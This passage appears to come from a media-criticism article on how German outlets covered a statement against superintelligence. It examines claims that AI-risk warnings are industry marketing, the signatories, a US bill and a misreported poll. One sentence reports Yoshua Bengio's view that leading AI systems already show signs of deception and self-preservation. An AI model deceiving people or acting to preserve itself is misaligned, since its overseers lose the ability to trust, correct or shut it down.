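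Fersen also points out that in the United States it is the opponents of regulation who dismiss the warnings as self-interested. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that many of the people issuing them were "paid to be doomers". David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of scaremongering to obtain rules that suited it. In Fersen's view, Germans who make the marketing argument are therefore unintentionally repeating the rhetoric of those who want to accelerate AI development. But Andreessen's use of the argument does not make it wrong, and Rudl reaches the opposite conclusion to his, that the companies should finally take responsibility. The example of Sacks is a stronger objection to AlgorithmWatch, which named the current US administration as a particular ally of these ideas, because the administration seems to like the prediction of powerful AI much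 more than the warning attached to it.

Fersen's best evidence is the list of people who signed the statement. Hinton and Russell have no obvious product to sell, and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 because he thought leading systems already showed signs of deception and self-preservation. Fersen also mentions Bannon and Beck, and covers the coalition's activity in 2026. On 15 September, Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders both spoke at an FLI event in Washington. Eight days later, Sanders and the congressman Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until federal oversight exists and create a department to regulate it. Unlike the statement, the bill specifies an authority. It would also affect systems that companies are already building, which makes it much harder to describe as convenient for them.

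Fersen was less careful with FLI's poll, where he repeated the press release's mistake of attributing the milder, conditional view to all 64%.

Schmollack, Halm, Adami and Rudl were all responding to the industry's warnings in 2026, not to the statement. In coverage of the statement, the view that such warnings are marketing appears in only half a sentence, in The Decoder, which noted that some people consider warnings of existential risk "exaggerated or even strategic". Its only example was LeCun's criticism of Amodei. Bomke did not ask Russell about this accusation, even after he told her that the companies would probably fail to deliver what they had promised investors.
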